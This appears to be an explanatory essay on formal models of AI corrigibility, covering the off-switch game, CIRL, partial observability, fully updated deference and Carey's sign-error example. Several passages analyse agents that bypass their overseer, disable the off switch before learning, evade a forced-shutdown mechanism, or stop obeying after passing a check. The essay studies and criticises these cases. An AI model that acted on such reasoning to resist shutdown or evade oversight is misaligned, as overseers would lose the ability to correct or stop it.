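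*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which a penalty for asking leads a robot to bypass an overseer who approves by default. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item at high speed from a loaded rack. The action is worth +430 if the rack is sound and -840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot can detect the fault, but the operator cannot, and she gives it a probability of 0.3. By her estimate the action is worth 0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it. She would intervene only if she thought a fault at least 34 per cent likely (430/1270). The robot can foresee that asking would incur a penalty of 100 and change nothing, so it goes ahead without asking even when it has detected the fault.

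If she were willing to stop the robot whenever it asked, a robot that had detected the fault should ask as long as it thought there was at least a 12 per cent chance (100/840) that she would mind the accident that much. The robot has fewer options than the agent in the off-switch game, because it can proceed or ask but cannot cancel the action itself. The example still shows how an overseer can make her own switch useless by judging each proposal reasonably on the evidence she has.

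*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. In its model, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while an overseer chooses whether to trust it or step in. In one simulation, the agent's original route across a grid ran through lava. The overseer knew nothing about the agent's goal, and when she stepped in she chose a random move that avoided the lava. Through separate trial and error, the agent learned to ask near the lava and the overseer learned to step in there. The agent finished its task without touching the lava.

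This overseer could not have predicted or planned the agent's route, but she could recognise the one thing that mattered. Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations when they trained two language models to play the two roles in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In both cases the designers set the costs and penalties, and the mathematical guarantees hold only if those settings give the two players suitably matched incentives. The work shows that a limited overseer can be worth asking under well-chosen incentives, but it does not show that an agent will find her worth asking under others.

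### When the game goes on

Mistakes do more harm when a shutdown also ends the agent's future work. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers an overseer who wrongly tells the agent to shut off in response to 10 per cent of its good proposals. Suppose the base example repeats for 100 rounds, each with a new action at the same odds. The overseer approves the other 90 per cent of good actions and says "wait" to every bad one, which cancels the action but leaves the agent running.

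In a single round, deferring to her is worth 6.3 and acting without her is worth 1. Over 100 rounds, an agent that never defers can expect a total of 100, while one that always defers can expect about 90, because she will probably shut it down by mistake early on. The plan with the highest expected total is to bypass her for the first 74 rounds and defer in the last 26, when a mistaken shutdown would forfeit fewer rounds. If she mistakenly told the agent to wait instead of shutting it down, always deferring would be worth 630. For a long-running agent, the overseer's accuracy about when to end its work altogether therefore matters far more than her accuracy about single actions.

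Freedman and Gleave suggest having the overseer judge only short, simple steps, on which she is less likely to err. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the length of the task, and so does the burden of asking. One reader of their essay doubted that small steps are always easier to judge. If an agent asked permission for each bit it sent over an internet connection, a person could inspect every bit without knowing what the message would do. Freedman agreed that this was a concern and that nobody had yet worked out the right step size in general.

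They also point out that their agents' failures are fairly mild. An agent that ignores an instruction to shut off usually pauses or looks for a better action, and is unlikely to carry out the one the overseer has just rejected. This is somewhat reassuring when the agent has proposed the action, but less so in the 100-round example, where the agent avoids a mistaken shutdown by not asking at all.

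### Several agents and one overseer

Agents that would each defer when alone may stop deferring when they work together. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) found special cases in which designers could induce several agents to defer by giving them suitable beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues later asked when agents that each defer alone will also defer as a group.

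In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. She knows what each campaign is worth but makes softmax errors with b = 1. Each agent believes its own campaign has a mean value of 0.48 and the other's has a mean of -0.48, both with a spread of 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's.

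With the other agent switched off, the limit for deferring is 1/2, and 0.48 is just below it. Each agent expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. When both are active, the first agent expects 0.39 if both ask, but 0.41 if it launches while the other asks. The second then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. Both launching without asking is therefore the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises. If an agent asked, the manager might mistakenly run only the other agent's campaign, which the asking agent expects to lose money.

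The threshold for normal beliefs explains the change when applied to what an agent adds to the result, given that the other has launched. For the first agent, this contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is therefore 0.16, and the mean is well above it.

If the joint result is the sum of the two separate values, each agent's contribution is the same whatever the other does, and agents that defer alone also defer together. Agrawal and colleagues proved this for any number of agents, but the result can fail if the joint value differs even slightly from the sum. For example, an extra 0.15 from running both campaigns would push an agent with a mean of 0.4 past the limit of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under many other ways of combining two actions.

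The advertising example depends on a very small margin, and its agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. It also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the best option left to her and the agents knew the value of every outcome, neither agent could gain by launching without her, however the two campaigns interacted.

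## Allowing for what the agent knows and the overseer does not

The calculations so far used a fixed accuracy for the overseer, whatever the agent had seen. But an agent that has inspected a storage rack or read a piece of code can often tell which proposals the overseer will misjudge. This gives it a reason to ask about some proposals and not others, even if she reasons perfectly from her own evidence.

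Garber and colleagues study this situation in the partially observable off-switch game, which keeps the moves and the common payoff of the original game but gives each player only part of the evidence. It goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a state, which is a full description of everything that affects the payoff, including what the overseer wants.
2. The agent and the overseer each make a private observation, which may reveal a lot about the state or nothing at all.
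3. They make the same moves as in the original game: the agent bypasses her, defers or switches itself off, and she gives a verdict if it defers.
4. Both players receive the action's value in that state if it goes ahead, and the value of shutdown, which is 0 in the examples below, if it does not.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's move for each observation the player might make. An optimal policy pair is a policy for the agent and a policy for the overseer that together have the highest expected payoff. Both players know the rules of the game. The overseer makes no errors of reasoning, and giving her verdict does not reduce the payoff, so her only disadvantage is that she has not seen what the agent has seen.

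### The file deletion game

An overseer wants to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job, written for either version 1.0 (legacy) or version 2.0 (modern), and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system deletes the files, and does so faster on version 2.0. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails to delete the files.

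| Overseer's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks before running the code. If the overseer has version 1.0, running it is worth +3 or -5 to her, an average of -1, so she stops it. If she has version 2.0, running it is worth -1 or +5, an average of 2, so she approves. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (-1 + 5)/4 = 1.

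The overseer judges modern code correctly but gets legacy code wrong, stopping it on the system it was written for and approving it on the system where it fails. An agent that sees legacy code expects -0.5 from asking her, 1 from running the code and 0 from switching off, so it runs the code. An agent that sees modern code expects 2.5 from asking and 0 from either running the code or switching off, so it asks. Together, the agent and overseer get an expected payoff of (3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

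A well-meaning agent with a rational overseer therefore sometimes bypasses her. Deferring is worthwhile only if a veto would lower the agent's estimate of the action's value. Her switch is informative even when the code is legacy, because a veto would reveal that she has version 1.0. But learning this would raise the agent's estimate of the code's value from 1 to 3.

Overman and Bayati say the result shows that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. "Resist" is a strong word for this example, because the agent only avoids asking for a verdict it expects to be wrong. The overseer would gladly give it standing permission to run legacy code, since that would raise her own payoff from 1 to 7/4. But acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move in the model, so an agent that uses this permission can't be distinguished from one that locks her out.

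Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the overseer can be a concern even when it raises her payoff in the model, because that payoff may not capture everything she cares about. The figure of 7/4 leaves out, for example, any wish she has to know what is running on her computer. A designer may therefore prefer an agent that always asks, even though this lowers the measured payoff by 3/4. Designs that rank deference above the task accept losses of this kind. One such design was analysed by its author in this same game.

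### When one player knows everything the other knows

A player's observation is redundant if the other player would learn nothing new about the state from it. Suppose the overseer watches a camera feed and the agent receives a blurred copy of it. The agent's observation is redundant because the overseer would learn nothing new from the copy. In the original off-switch game, the agent's observations are redundant because the overseer already knows the action's value.

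Garber and colleagues proved that if the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always defers. If the overseer's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never defers. So whichever of them knows everything the other knows can make the decision alone without lowering the payoff, even if neither knows the full state.

The proof is easiest to follow when the overseer can work out exactly what the agent has seen:

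1. Take any optimal policy pair. In each situation it results in the action either going ahead or not.
2. Since the overseer knows both observations, she can work out which of these would happen.
3. If the agent always defers, she can give that result as her verdict. The payoff is the same, so always deferring is optimal too.

The argument also holds when the agent has only a blurred copy. If the agent had the clear picture, always deferring would be optimal by the steps above. An agent that always defers ignores its picture, so blurring the picture does not change the payoff. Blurring also cannot make any other policy pair better than the old optimum, so always deferring is still optimal. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged covers an overseer whose observations are redundant.

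In the file deletion game, an agent that could not see the type of code would have redundant observations. It would do best to ask every time, for a payoff of 1, since running the code every time would yield only 0.5. In the opposite case, an agent that could see both the code and the computer's version number could run only matching code, for a payoff of 2, without ever asking.

Capable agents may often come close to knowing everything their overseers know. An agent with access to its overseer's files, messages and sensors may see everything she sees. If it could also observe what she wants, it would have no reason in this model to consult her. Her verdict is usually worth having because it reflects her preferences, which count as private information even if she knows less than the agent about everything else.

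The result also applies to single occasions. When the agent can tell what the overseer has seen, it need not ask her. When it can tell from its own observations that she knows what it has seen, it can always defer. Her being well informed is not enough if the agent cannot tell that she is.

### What counts as more information

These results suggest that an agent will defer more as its overseer learns more or as the agent itself learns less. To test this, Garber and colleagues define one set of observations as more informative than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. For example, knowing that a system is version 1.1 is more informative than knowing only that its version number begins with 1, because deleting the last digit reduces the first observation to the second.

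The noise must not pass information from one player to the other. Suppose the agent sees one of two tossed coins and the overseer sees the other, and the action is worth 2 if the coins differ and -1 if they match. Their best expected payoff is 3/4. Now suppose instead that the agent sees nothing, and the overseer sees only a light that shows whether the coins differ. The overseer can now approve the action exactly when it is good, for an expected payoff of 1, even though neither player knows how either coin landed. The light combines what the two players saw in the first case, so it works more like a message than like noise.

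The definition therefore requires noise that affects each player's observation separately, although both may depend on a shared random draw. Garber and colleagues use a theorem from *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) to show that more informative observations never lower the payoff of an optimal policy pair. However, more informative observations can make the agent defer either more or less often.

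### Telling the overseer more, or the agent less

In a second file deletion game, the overseer's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The code is either type A, which works on 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works on 1.1 and 2.0. All six combinations of version and type are equally likely, and only the agent can see the type.

| Overseer's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | -5 |
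| Version 1.1 | -2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the overseer can see only the first digit of the version number. If the digit is 2, she should always approve. If it is 1, running type A is worth -0.5 on average and running type B is worth -1, so she should stop the code whichever type the agent asks about. For type A, the agent then expects 1 from asking and 2/3 from running the code unasked. For type B, the figures are 1 and 1/3. So the agent always asks, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

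If she can see the full version number, then in the optimal policy pair she stops the code on version 1.0 and approves it on 1.1 and 2.0. These decisions are right for all type B code, but for type A they would block a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allow a loss of 2 on version 1.1. The agent therefore runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. The code now runs in every case except type B on version 1.0, which is worth -5, and the payoff rises to (1 - 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

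The agent defers less even though the overseer has learned more. She has become a better judge overall, since an agent that always asked her would now earn 7/6 instead of 1. But she has become better at judging type B and worse at judging type A, and the agent knows which type it has.

Reducing what the agent knows can have the same effect. In another of their examples, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but may introduce new ones. The programmer, who is the overseer, knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the agent knows how many bugs there are.

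| Overseer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | -4 | -1 | +2 |

All six cases are equally likely. A novice should always accept the offer, and an expert who cannot see the number of bugs should refuse it. If the agent can tell all three levels apart, it asks when there are few or some bugs and acts without asking when there are many, because in that case even an expert gains from its help. The agent therefore helps in exactly the cases where its help is worth something, and the expected payoff is 11/6.

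If the agent can no longer distinguish "some" from "many", it has to treat them alike. Asking in both cases would secure the novice's gains of 3 and 4 but miss the expert's gain of 2. Going ahead in both cases is better, because it secures all three gains but also incurs the expert's loss of only 1. The agent now knows less and defers less often, asking only when there are few bugs, and the payoff falls to 10/6.

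Garber and colleagues explain the mechanism by looking at the sets of states in which the two players can make the action happen. Each player can act only on what it can observe, so the players cannot achieve some sets. New information lets them achieve more, and an optimal policy pair achieves the best available set. Whether this requires the agent to ask more or less depends on the payoffs. Seeing the full version number made it possible to exclude the -5 and nothing else, which required the agent to run type A without asking. Seeing the exact level of bugs made it possible to exclude the expert's two losses and nothing else, which required the agent to ask more.

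Asking can signal what the agent has seen, but the effects in both examples remain even if the overseer ignores that signal. The examples prove that extra information can make the agent defer less, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice.

### A slightly wider message channel

An agent that bypasses its overseer because she lacks some information might instead tell her what she is missing. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages, which carry no penalty, before the agent moves. They find that if the channel is too narrow to convey everything the agent has seen, the agent can defer less than it would with no channel.

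Suppose the code comes in three types, which only the agent can see, and the computer in four models, which only the overseer can see. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The payoffs are adapted from an example in the paper, with slightly different values for type Z to break a tie in the published version between the plan that bypasses the overseer and always asking.

| Overseer's computer | Type X | Type Y | Type Z |
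|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +5 | -10 | -2 |
| Model 2 | -10 | +5 | -2 |
| Model 3 | -10 | -10 | +3 |
| Model 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

- With no messages, the agent always asks. The overseer approves only on model 4, and the payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. Running type Z unasked would lower it to 29/12, or about 2.42.
- With two possible messages, the agent uses one for X and the other for Y, asks about both, and runs Z without asking. The payoff is 39/12 = 3.25. If it always asked, two types would have to share a message, and the best payoff would be 38/12, or about 3.17.
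- With three possible messages, the agent can identify every type. It always asks again, and the payoff is 43/12, or about 3.58.

The second message is valuable because it helps the overseer tell X from Y, where her mistakes do the most harm. Adding Z to either message would make X and Y harder to tell apart, so the agent doesn't ask about Z. In this example it still asks two-thirds of the time. But if X and Y were rarer and their stakes proportionally higher, the result of the comparison would be the same, and the agent could ask arbitrarily rarely. Adding a single message can therefore make an agent that always defers into one that almost never does.

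Letting the overseer send the agent a message can also make it both defer to her and bypass her more often. In one of the paper's examples, the agent makes one of five equally likely observations. With no messages, it asks her after one of them and switches itself off after the other four. If she can first send it a message with two possible values, it asks 40 per cent of the time instead of 20, but it also acts without asking 20 per cent of the time, which it never did before. The frequency of deferring is therefore not a sufficient measure of how much control she has.

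### When the agent can report everything

The difficulty disappears if the agent can tell the overseer everything it has observed. Its observations are then redundant, so there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers. In the first file deletion game, the agent only needs to say whether the code is legacy or modern. The overseer then approves matching code and stops the rest, and the payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, up from 7/4 when the agent ran legacy code without asking.

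The table gives the expected payoffs in all the versions of the file deletion and bug-fixing games above.

| Game | Always asks, no report | Best policy pair, no report | Always asks, full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Three versions, overseer sees first digit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three versions, overseer sees full number | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Bugs, agent sees only "few" or "more" | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
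| Bugs, agent sees all three levels | 1.5 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

If the agent reports everything it knows, deferring is always at least as good as the best the pair could do without the report. Without the report, always asking lowers the payoff in four of the five games, so a designer who wants an agent that always asks has good reason to have it report what it knows too.

The overseer could instead tell the agent everything she has observed. In the first file deletion game, telling it her version number would also raise the payoff to 2. But her observations would then be redundant instead of the agent's, and the agent would no longer need her verdict. The payoff is the same whichever player reports, so a designer who looks only at the payoff has no reason to prefer the arrangement that leaves the overseer in charge.

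A report from the agent helps the overseer only if she can understand it. The medieval reader could not understand the air conditioner's blueprint, so the agent would have to tell her what the design will do, and she would have to trust the agent about the physics. The model leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that a message gives her the same knowledge as seeing for herself.

### What the model leaves out

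The game lasts one round, so the overseer cannot learn from the results. In Tong's warehouse example, the robot knows that a rack is faulty and the operator does not. If the robot attempts the high-speed grasp, it has a 90 per cent chance of dropping the item or toppling the stack, neither of which ever happens when the rack is sound. After either accident, the operator would know about the fault and could stop the next attempt. When the evidence is less clear, she needs more rounds, and the number depends on how much she learns from each outcome and how far she is from wanting to intervene. Playing more rounds can therefore reduce the agent's private information, though in this case she learns of the danger only from an accident. It can also give the agent a new reason to bypass her, if one mistaken shutdown would end all its later work.

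Leaving out any penalty for asking makes deferring look more attractive than it usually is. When the overseer in the three-version game sees only the first digit, the agent gains 1/3 by asking about type A code. If the penalty for each question were larger than that, the agent would run type A code without asking, and no version of the game would remain in which it always asks. A penalty also weakens the result about redundant observations, which guarantees only that always deferring is one of the best policies. If the agent could do equally well without asking, even a tiny penalty would make not asking the better choice.

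All the reassuring results depend on the shared payoff, so removing it does more damage. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that designers should expect the first version of an advanced system to contain errors, and should want it to accept human redirection despite them. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, an agent tries to learn what a person wants and help her get it.) Suppose an error led the agent in the first file deletion game to value every job it ran equally, whether or not the code worked. It would run every job without asking, and the overseer's expected payoff would be 0.5. Giving her more information would not make the agent defer. If she forced it to ask, it would have no reason to report the type of code honestly, so even an unlimited message channel might be useless to her.

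The last simplification is that the two policies are chosen together, as if the agent and the overseer had agreed on the best plan in advance. A real agent and overseer may settle on a worse plan. In the first file deletion game, the agent might ask only about legacy code and switch itself off when it sees modern code. The overseer, knowing this, would approve on version 1.0 and stop the code on version 2.0. Neither could do better by changing only its own policy, yet the payoff would be 3/4, less than half of what the best plan achieves. The best plan may also be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every such problem quickly as the number of possible observations grows.

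An agreed plan can also prevent bypassing. Suppose Tong's robot and operator agree that it will ask only when it has found a fault, and that she will then stop it if she minds accidents. If the chance of a fault is 0.3, the chance that she minds accidents is 0.5, the loss is 840, and asking reduces the payoff by 100, the plan is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 - 100) = 96 more on average than never asking.

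## Checking whether the agent's reason to ask will last

An agent that shares its overseer's interests asks her because it does not know whether she would want the action. Her answers and anything else it learns about her reduce that uncertainty. The agent may therefore lose its reason to ask, even if her judgement is as good as ever.

### What learning does to the thresholds

Suppose the base example repeats, with an action worth either +10 or -20. The overseer's verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, and the agent gradually becomes more confident that the action is good.

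| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to her | Accuracy she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 4.4 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 6.8 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

If the overseer sometimes makes mistakes, deferring stops being the agent's best option when its confidence that the action is good reaches about 0.89. Even if she is always right, the advantage of asking her is 20 times the probability that the action is bad, so it falls from 6 to 1 as the agent's confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

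If the agent's beliefs are normally distributed and the overseer stays equally noisy, halving the agent's spread makes the range of means at which it defers a quarter as wide. With b = 1, reducing the spread from 2 to 1 narrows the range from between -2 and 2 to between -0.5 and 0.5. Learning also moves the mean, often out of this narrower range. An agent with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2 will defer now, but it can calculate that it has only a 19 per cent chance of still wanting to defer after evidence halves its spread.

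Milli and colleagues saw a similar decline in simulations of a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. The robot obeyed less and less, until it followed her only when she gave the best possible order, which it would have carried out without being told. When the person was more erratic, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more by overruling her.

### Fully updated deference

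Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks that, because of this decline, making an agent uncertain will not keep it correctable. His objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that an agent that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a silly example. An agent is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes for the off switch, so it rules out blue paperclips and is left with two equally likely theories. If it acts on one of them, or makes half of each product, it expects half of the achievable value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, so it should prefer shutdown as long as it expects them to achieve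 more than half of that value. With a thousand equally likely theories, they would need to achieve only more than a thousandth, so great uncertainty seems to make shutdown very attractive.

Yudkowsky points out that the agent can instead refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then achieve nearly all of the value itself. This is better for the agent than shutdown unless people would do about as well without it, however many theories there are. If the agent can foresee that it will learn which theory is right, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it does.

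Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a small-scale version of this, in which an agent disables the switch and learns by another route. In the base example, at a confidence of 0.7, deferring to the overseer, who is right 80 per cent of the time, is worth 4.4. Suppose the agent could instead read her old messages and judge the action correctly 95 per cent of the time. Deciding for itself would then be worth 6.35. If it left the switch alone and there were a 20 per cent chance that she would stop it before it finished, regardless of the action's value, this would fall to about 5.1. The agent would therefore do better to disable the switch first.

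Stuart Russell's answer is to treat "keep observing" as an action like any other. If observing is certain to be harmless, he sees no problem with the agent continuing. If it might do harm, perhaps because the agent is using scarce resources, the agent has a reason to ask about that too. But this relies on the overseer being able to tell when observing is harmful. If she can only partly predict the agent, she may be unable to tell harmless research from preparation for something she would hate. Her verdict is then close to a guess, so the agent has little reason to wait for it.

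### The reply from supporters of assistance games

Supporters of assistance games (now the usual name for CIRL) make the more basic reply that an agent does no harm by acting on people's values if it has learned them correctly. Yudkowsky largely agrees, saying that a perfect rule for learning values would produce an AI system that people never needed to stop. But they would still be unable to stop it, so they could not correct the rule if it contained a mistake.

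Russell thinks the paperclip example misrepresents the proposal. An agent should start with a weak prior, meaning starting probabilities that leave many possibilities open, and gradually narrow the possibilities down. While it can still learn something useful, it will act cautiously and ask permission. It could become certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He adds that if the agent's final idea of what people want were slightly wrong but still secured them 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

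Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops asking once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the trouble, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that any learning rule people can state today would leave this average far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side, but identifies the main question as whether the agent can end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

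Some doubt can remain even when the model is right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent that learns by watching a person may be unable to become certain of her true goal, even if she always acts on it perfectly. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that a guest wants only coffee or is happy with either coffee or tea. She takes coffee. A guest who was happy with either would have done so half the time, so the probability that she wants only coffee rises only to two-thirds. The paper treats this as a limitation of learning by observation. But the remaining doubt also gives the assistant a reason to ask, because one question would settle the matter, and it would have no such reason if no answer could resolve the doubt.

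### When the agent's model is wrong

Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent measures an error by how much people lose from it. Designers can't choose the size of their errors in that sense, because a tiny mistake in a formula can cause a large loss. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey works through a case where the mistake is a single wrong sign.

The agent chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan whose value depends on something the overseer knows about her own preferences and the agent does not. The risky plan is worth 2 in one case and -50 in the other, and the two cases are equally likely. The agent has the correct formula for this value nine times in ten. Otherwise, a sign error makes it believe the risky plan is worth 2 in the first case and 54 in the second.

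An agent with the error takes the risky plan whatever she tells it. Giving it the option to shut down partway through doesn't help. The agent may learn from her command to stop exactly which case it is in, but carrying on scores higher under its formula in both. The switch is therefore not informative, even though her command may have resolved the agent's uncertainty about her preferences. In one case in twenty she loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 to her, she can expect an overall loss whatever orders she gives.

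She can do better if a separate mechanism forces the agent to shut down on command. She orders the safe plan, and then orders a shutdown if the agent has started on the risky one. She gets 1 from agents with the correct formula and 0 from faulty ones, which the mechanism stops, so her average is 0.9. But a faulty agent that can avoid the point where the mechanism operates will do so, and she again expects a loss.

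This is a serious problem for the reply that an agent does no harm if it is right about our values. People need an off switch mostly for when the agent is wrong, which is exactly when Carey's faulty agent has no reason to respect it. According to the paper, a wrong prior could easily produce the same failure.

Carey also shows how a robot can misunderstand its overseer's orders. Milli and colleagues had suggested that a robot should obey for a while and check how well its model accounts for the overseer's orders. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. The overseer keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's model predicts her orders perfectly. The robot passes the check, stops taking orders and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore every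 later command to stop while its records showed complete agreement with her.

The agent can also stop asking early if it misjudges her accuracy. In the base example, suppose the agent believes that she is right 80 per cent of the time, but she approves everything because she cannot follow the proposals. One approval raises its confidence from 0.7 to 0.90, which is high enough that it would not defer to her about that action again. It now expects 7.1 from acting, but the true figure is still 1 because her approval contained no information.

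A reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argued that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the agent knows exactly how people are irrational. In the reader's view, the problem with a fully updated agent comes from errors in its model of people or in its prior. A coauthor replied that removing all error from such models seems impossible without simulating whole human minds, and preferred to look for agents that can tolerate some error.

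### Neth's two objections

Neth argues that an agent may decline to defer even without errors like these. One reason is that it may not value learning. Good's theorem fails if the agent gives any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly, and in some situations the agent will then do best to refuse free information. Neth expects advanced agents to have this doubt about themselves, since they are physical systems that can fail. Agents that use ranges of probability instead of exact figures, or that give extra weight to the worst case, may also avoid information.

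Whether this endangers the overseer depends on what the agent does instead of asking. Consider a cautious agent that starts from the worst outcome and weights each possible improvement on it by the square of its probability. In the base example, with a confidence of 0.7 and an overseer who is right 75 per cent of the time, this agent values deferring at about -0.1, while an ordinary agent would value it at 3.75. The cautious agent therefore refuses to ask, but it switches itself off, so the overseer hardly loses control. The danger is greater when carrying on is the safe choice and stopping is the gamble, as it might be for a system that runs a patient's ventilator. With the same numbers and the roles reversed, the agent would carry on without asking.

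Neth also objects that the agent may not expect to learn what people actually prefer. Alice may lie to Rob about the hotel, deceive herself, or answer strategically, and Rob may mishear her. If Rob is 90 per cent sure she would like the hotel, booking it is worth 40. If her answer is misleading one time in fifty, asking her and doing as she says is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding would still be worth 40, but only because Rob would book the room whatever she said, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

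If there is any chance of a misleading answer, however small, a sufficiently confident agent no longer benefits from deferring, and learning can make the agent that confident. Designers could try to make the agent assume that people never mislead it, but Neth points out that such an agent would be badly handicapped at tasks that require it to understand people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

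One can answer that Rob is right to book if its confidence is justified. Neth agrees, but replies that whether it is justified depends on Rob's prior. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to state correctly what people want. They gain little if they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Even an agent that nearly always defers could do permanent harm the one time it does not. Neth borrows Russell's example of an agent whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent is confident enough, it will carry out the plan without asking.

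This objection seems stronger than the one about learning because it doesn't depend on an unusual theory of choice. It requires only that the agent is very sure of itself and that the overseer is sometimes misunderstood.

### Knowing that people want "stop" to mean stop

Paul Christiano shares the worry about assistance games but is more hopeful about correctable agents. In a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, he writes that if an agent accepts correction only because this serves long-term values it shares with its overseer, a slight difference in those values could make them adversaries. He proposes instead an agent that serves the overseer's short-term preferences, including those about how it treats her. When she presses the switch, the agent stops because she wants it to, even if the press does not change its estimate of the action's value.

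Such an agent could know little of what she values. Christiano argues that even without an accurate model of people's preferences, an agent can predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. The agent should have little trouble predicting how happy she would be with a plan to disable her switch.

Learning then has the opposite effect from the one in the off-switch game, because a better-informed agent is surer that she wants it to stop. In the base example, an agent that is certain the action is good expects 10 from acting and 8 from deferring to the overseer, who is right 80 per cent of the time. If it knows that she would count a bypass as a loss of more than 2, it will defer however confident it becomes. For an action worth 1,000, the loss would have to exceed 200. An agent that weighs her objection against the benefits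 of the task must therefore know both that she objects and roughly how strongly.

Thorstad makes a related argument about a formal case for expecting agents to resist shutdown. That case assumes that an agent doesn't care, apart from the consequences, whether it has tried to interfere with its off button. This may be reasonable before anyone has given an order. But once a person has asked the agent to shut down, interfering also means disobeying her, and an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would probably care about that. It may generally prefer to stay on and still prefer to shut down when asked. Thorstad grants that an agent that cares little about people's preferences would care little about disobeying them.

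Yudkowsky has suggested that predicting the overseer's objection seems easy only because people find it easy. Christiano disagrees. He says that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing the deception, so an agent clever enough to deceive her should be able to tell that it is doing so. He also expects more capable agents to predict her better. Yudkowsky also worries that a system that seemed correctable while less intelligent than people might behave quite differently once it could reason further about the same principle. Christiano doubts this because he expects the principle to shape how the agent reasons rather than be something it reconsiders.

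Christiano concedes that his argument applies mostly to situations like those the agent met in training, and that a learned habit of accepting correction does not itself protect against failures elsewhere. A sign error in the agent's model of the overseer's short-term preferences would be as damaging as the one in Carey's example. Carey wants a small verified module, whereas Christiano relies on a prediction that he thinks will be easy for a trained system.

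Christiano's proposal has an advantage for an overseer who can only partly predict the agent, because it does not require her verdict to be accurate. The agent stops when she tells it to, even if it is sure she is mistaken. She still has to notice that something is wrong first, so Christiano also wants the agent to keep her informed about what it is doing.

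## Allowing for an agent that expects to be modelled

The agent in the off-switch game predicts how the overseer will respond before it decides whether to ask her. She can reason about the agent in the same way. If she knows when it tends to ask, its question is evidence of what it has seen. She might also decline to run it if she predicts that it would resist shutdown. An agent that expects her to reason this way can adjust its behaviour in response.

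### What the overseer can learn from a question

Garber and colleagues describe deferring as a form of implicit communication. In the first file deletion game, an overseer who knows the agent's policy can infer from the agent's question that the code is modern. This inference does not change her verdicts in that game, but it does in others.

The following example adds a story to one of the paper's payoff tables. A robot offers to clean a kitchen worktop. Only the overseer knows which of three materials the worktop is made of, and only the robot knows whether it has brought oil soap or bleach. All six combinations are equally likely, and leaving the worktop dirty has a payoff of 0.

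| Overseer's worktop | Oil soap | Bleach |
|---|---|---|
| Laminate | +1 | +1 |
| Oak | +2 | -3 |
| Limestone | -4 | -4 |

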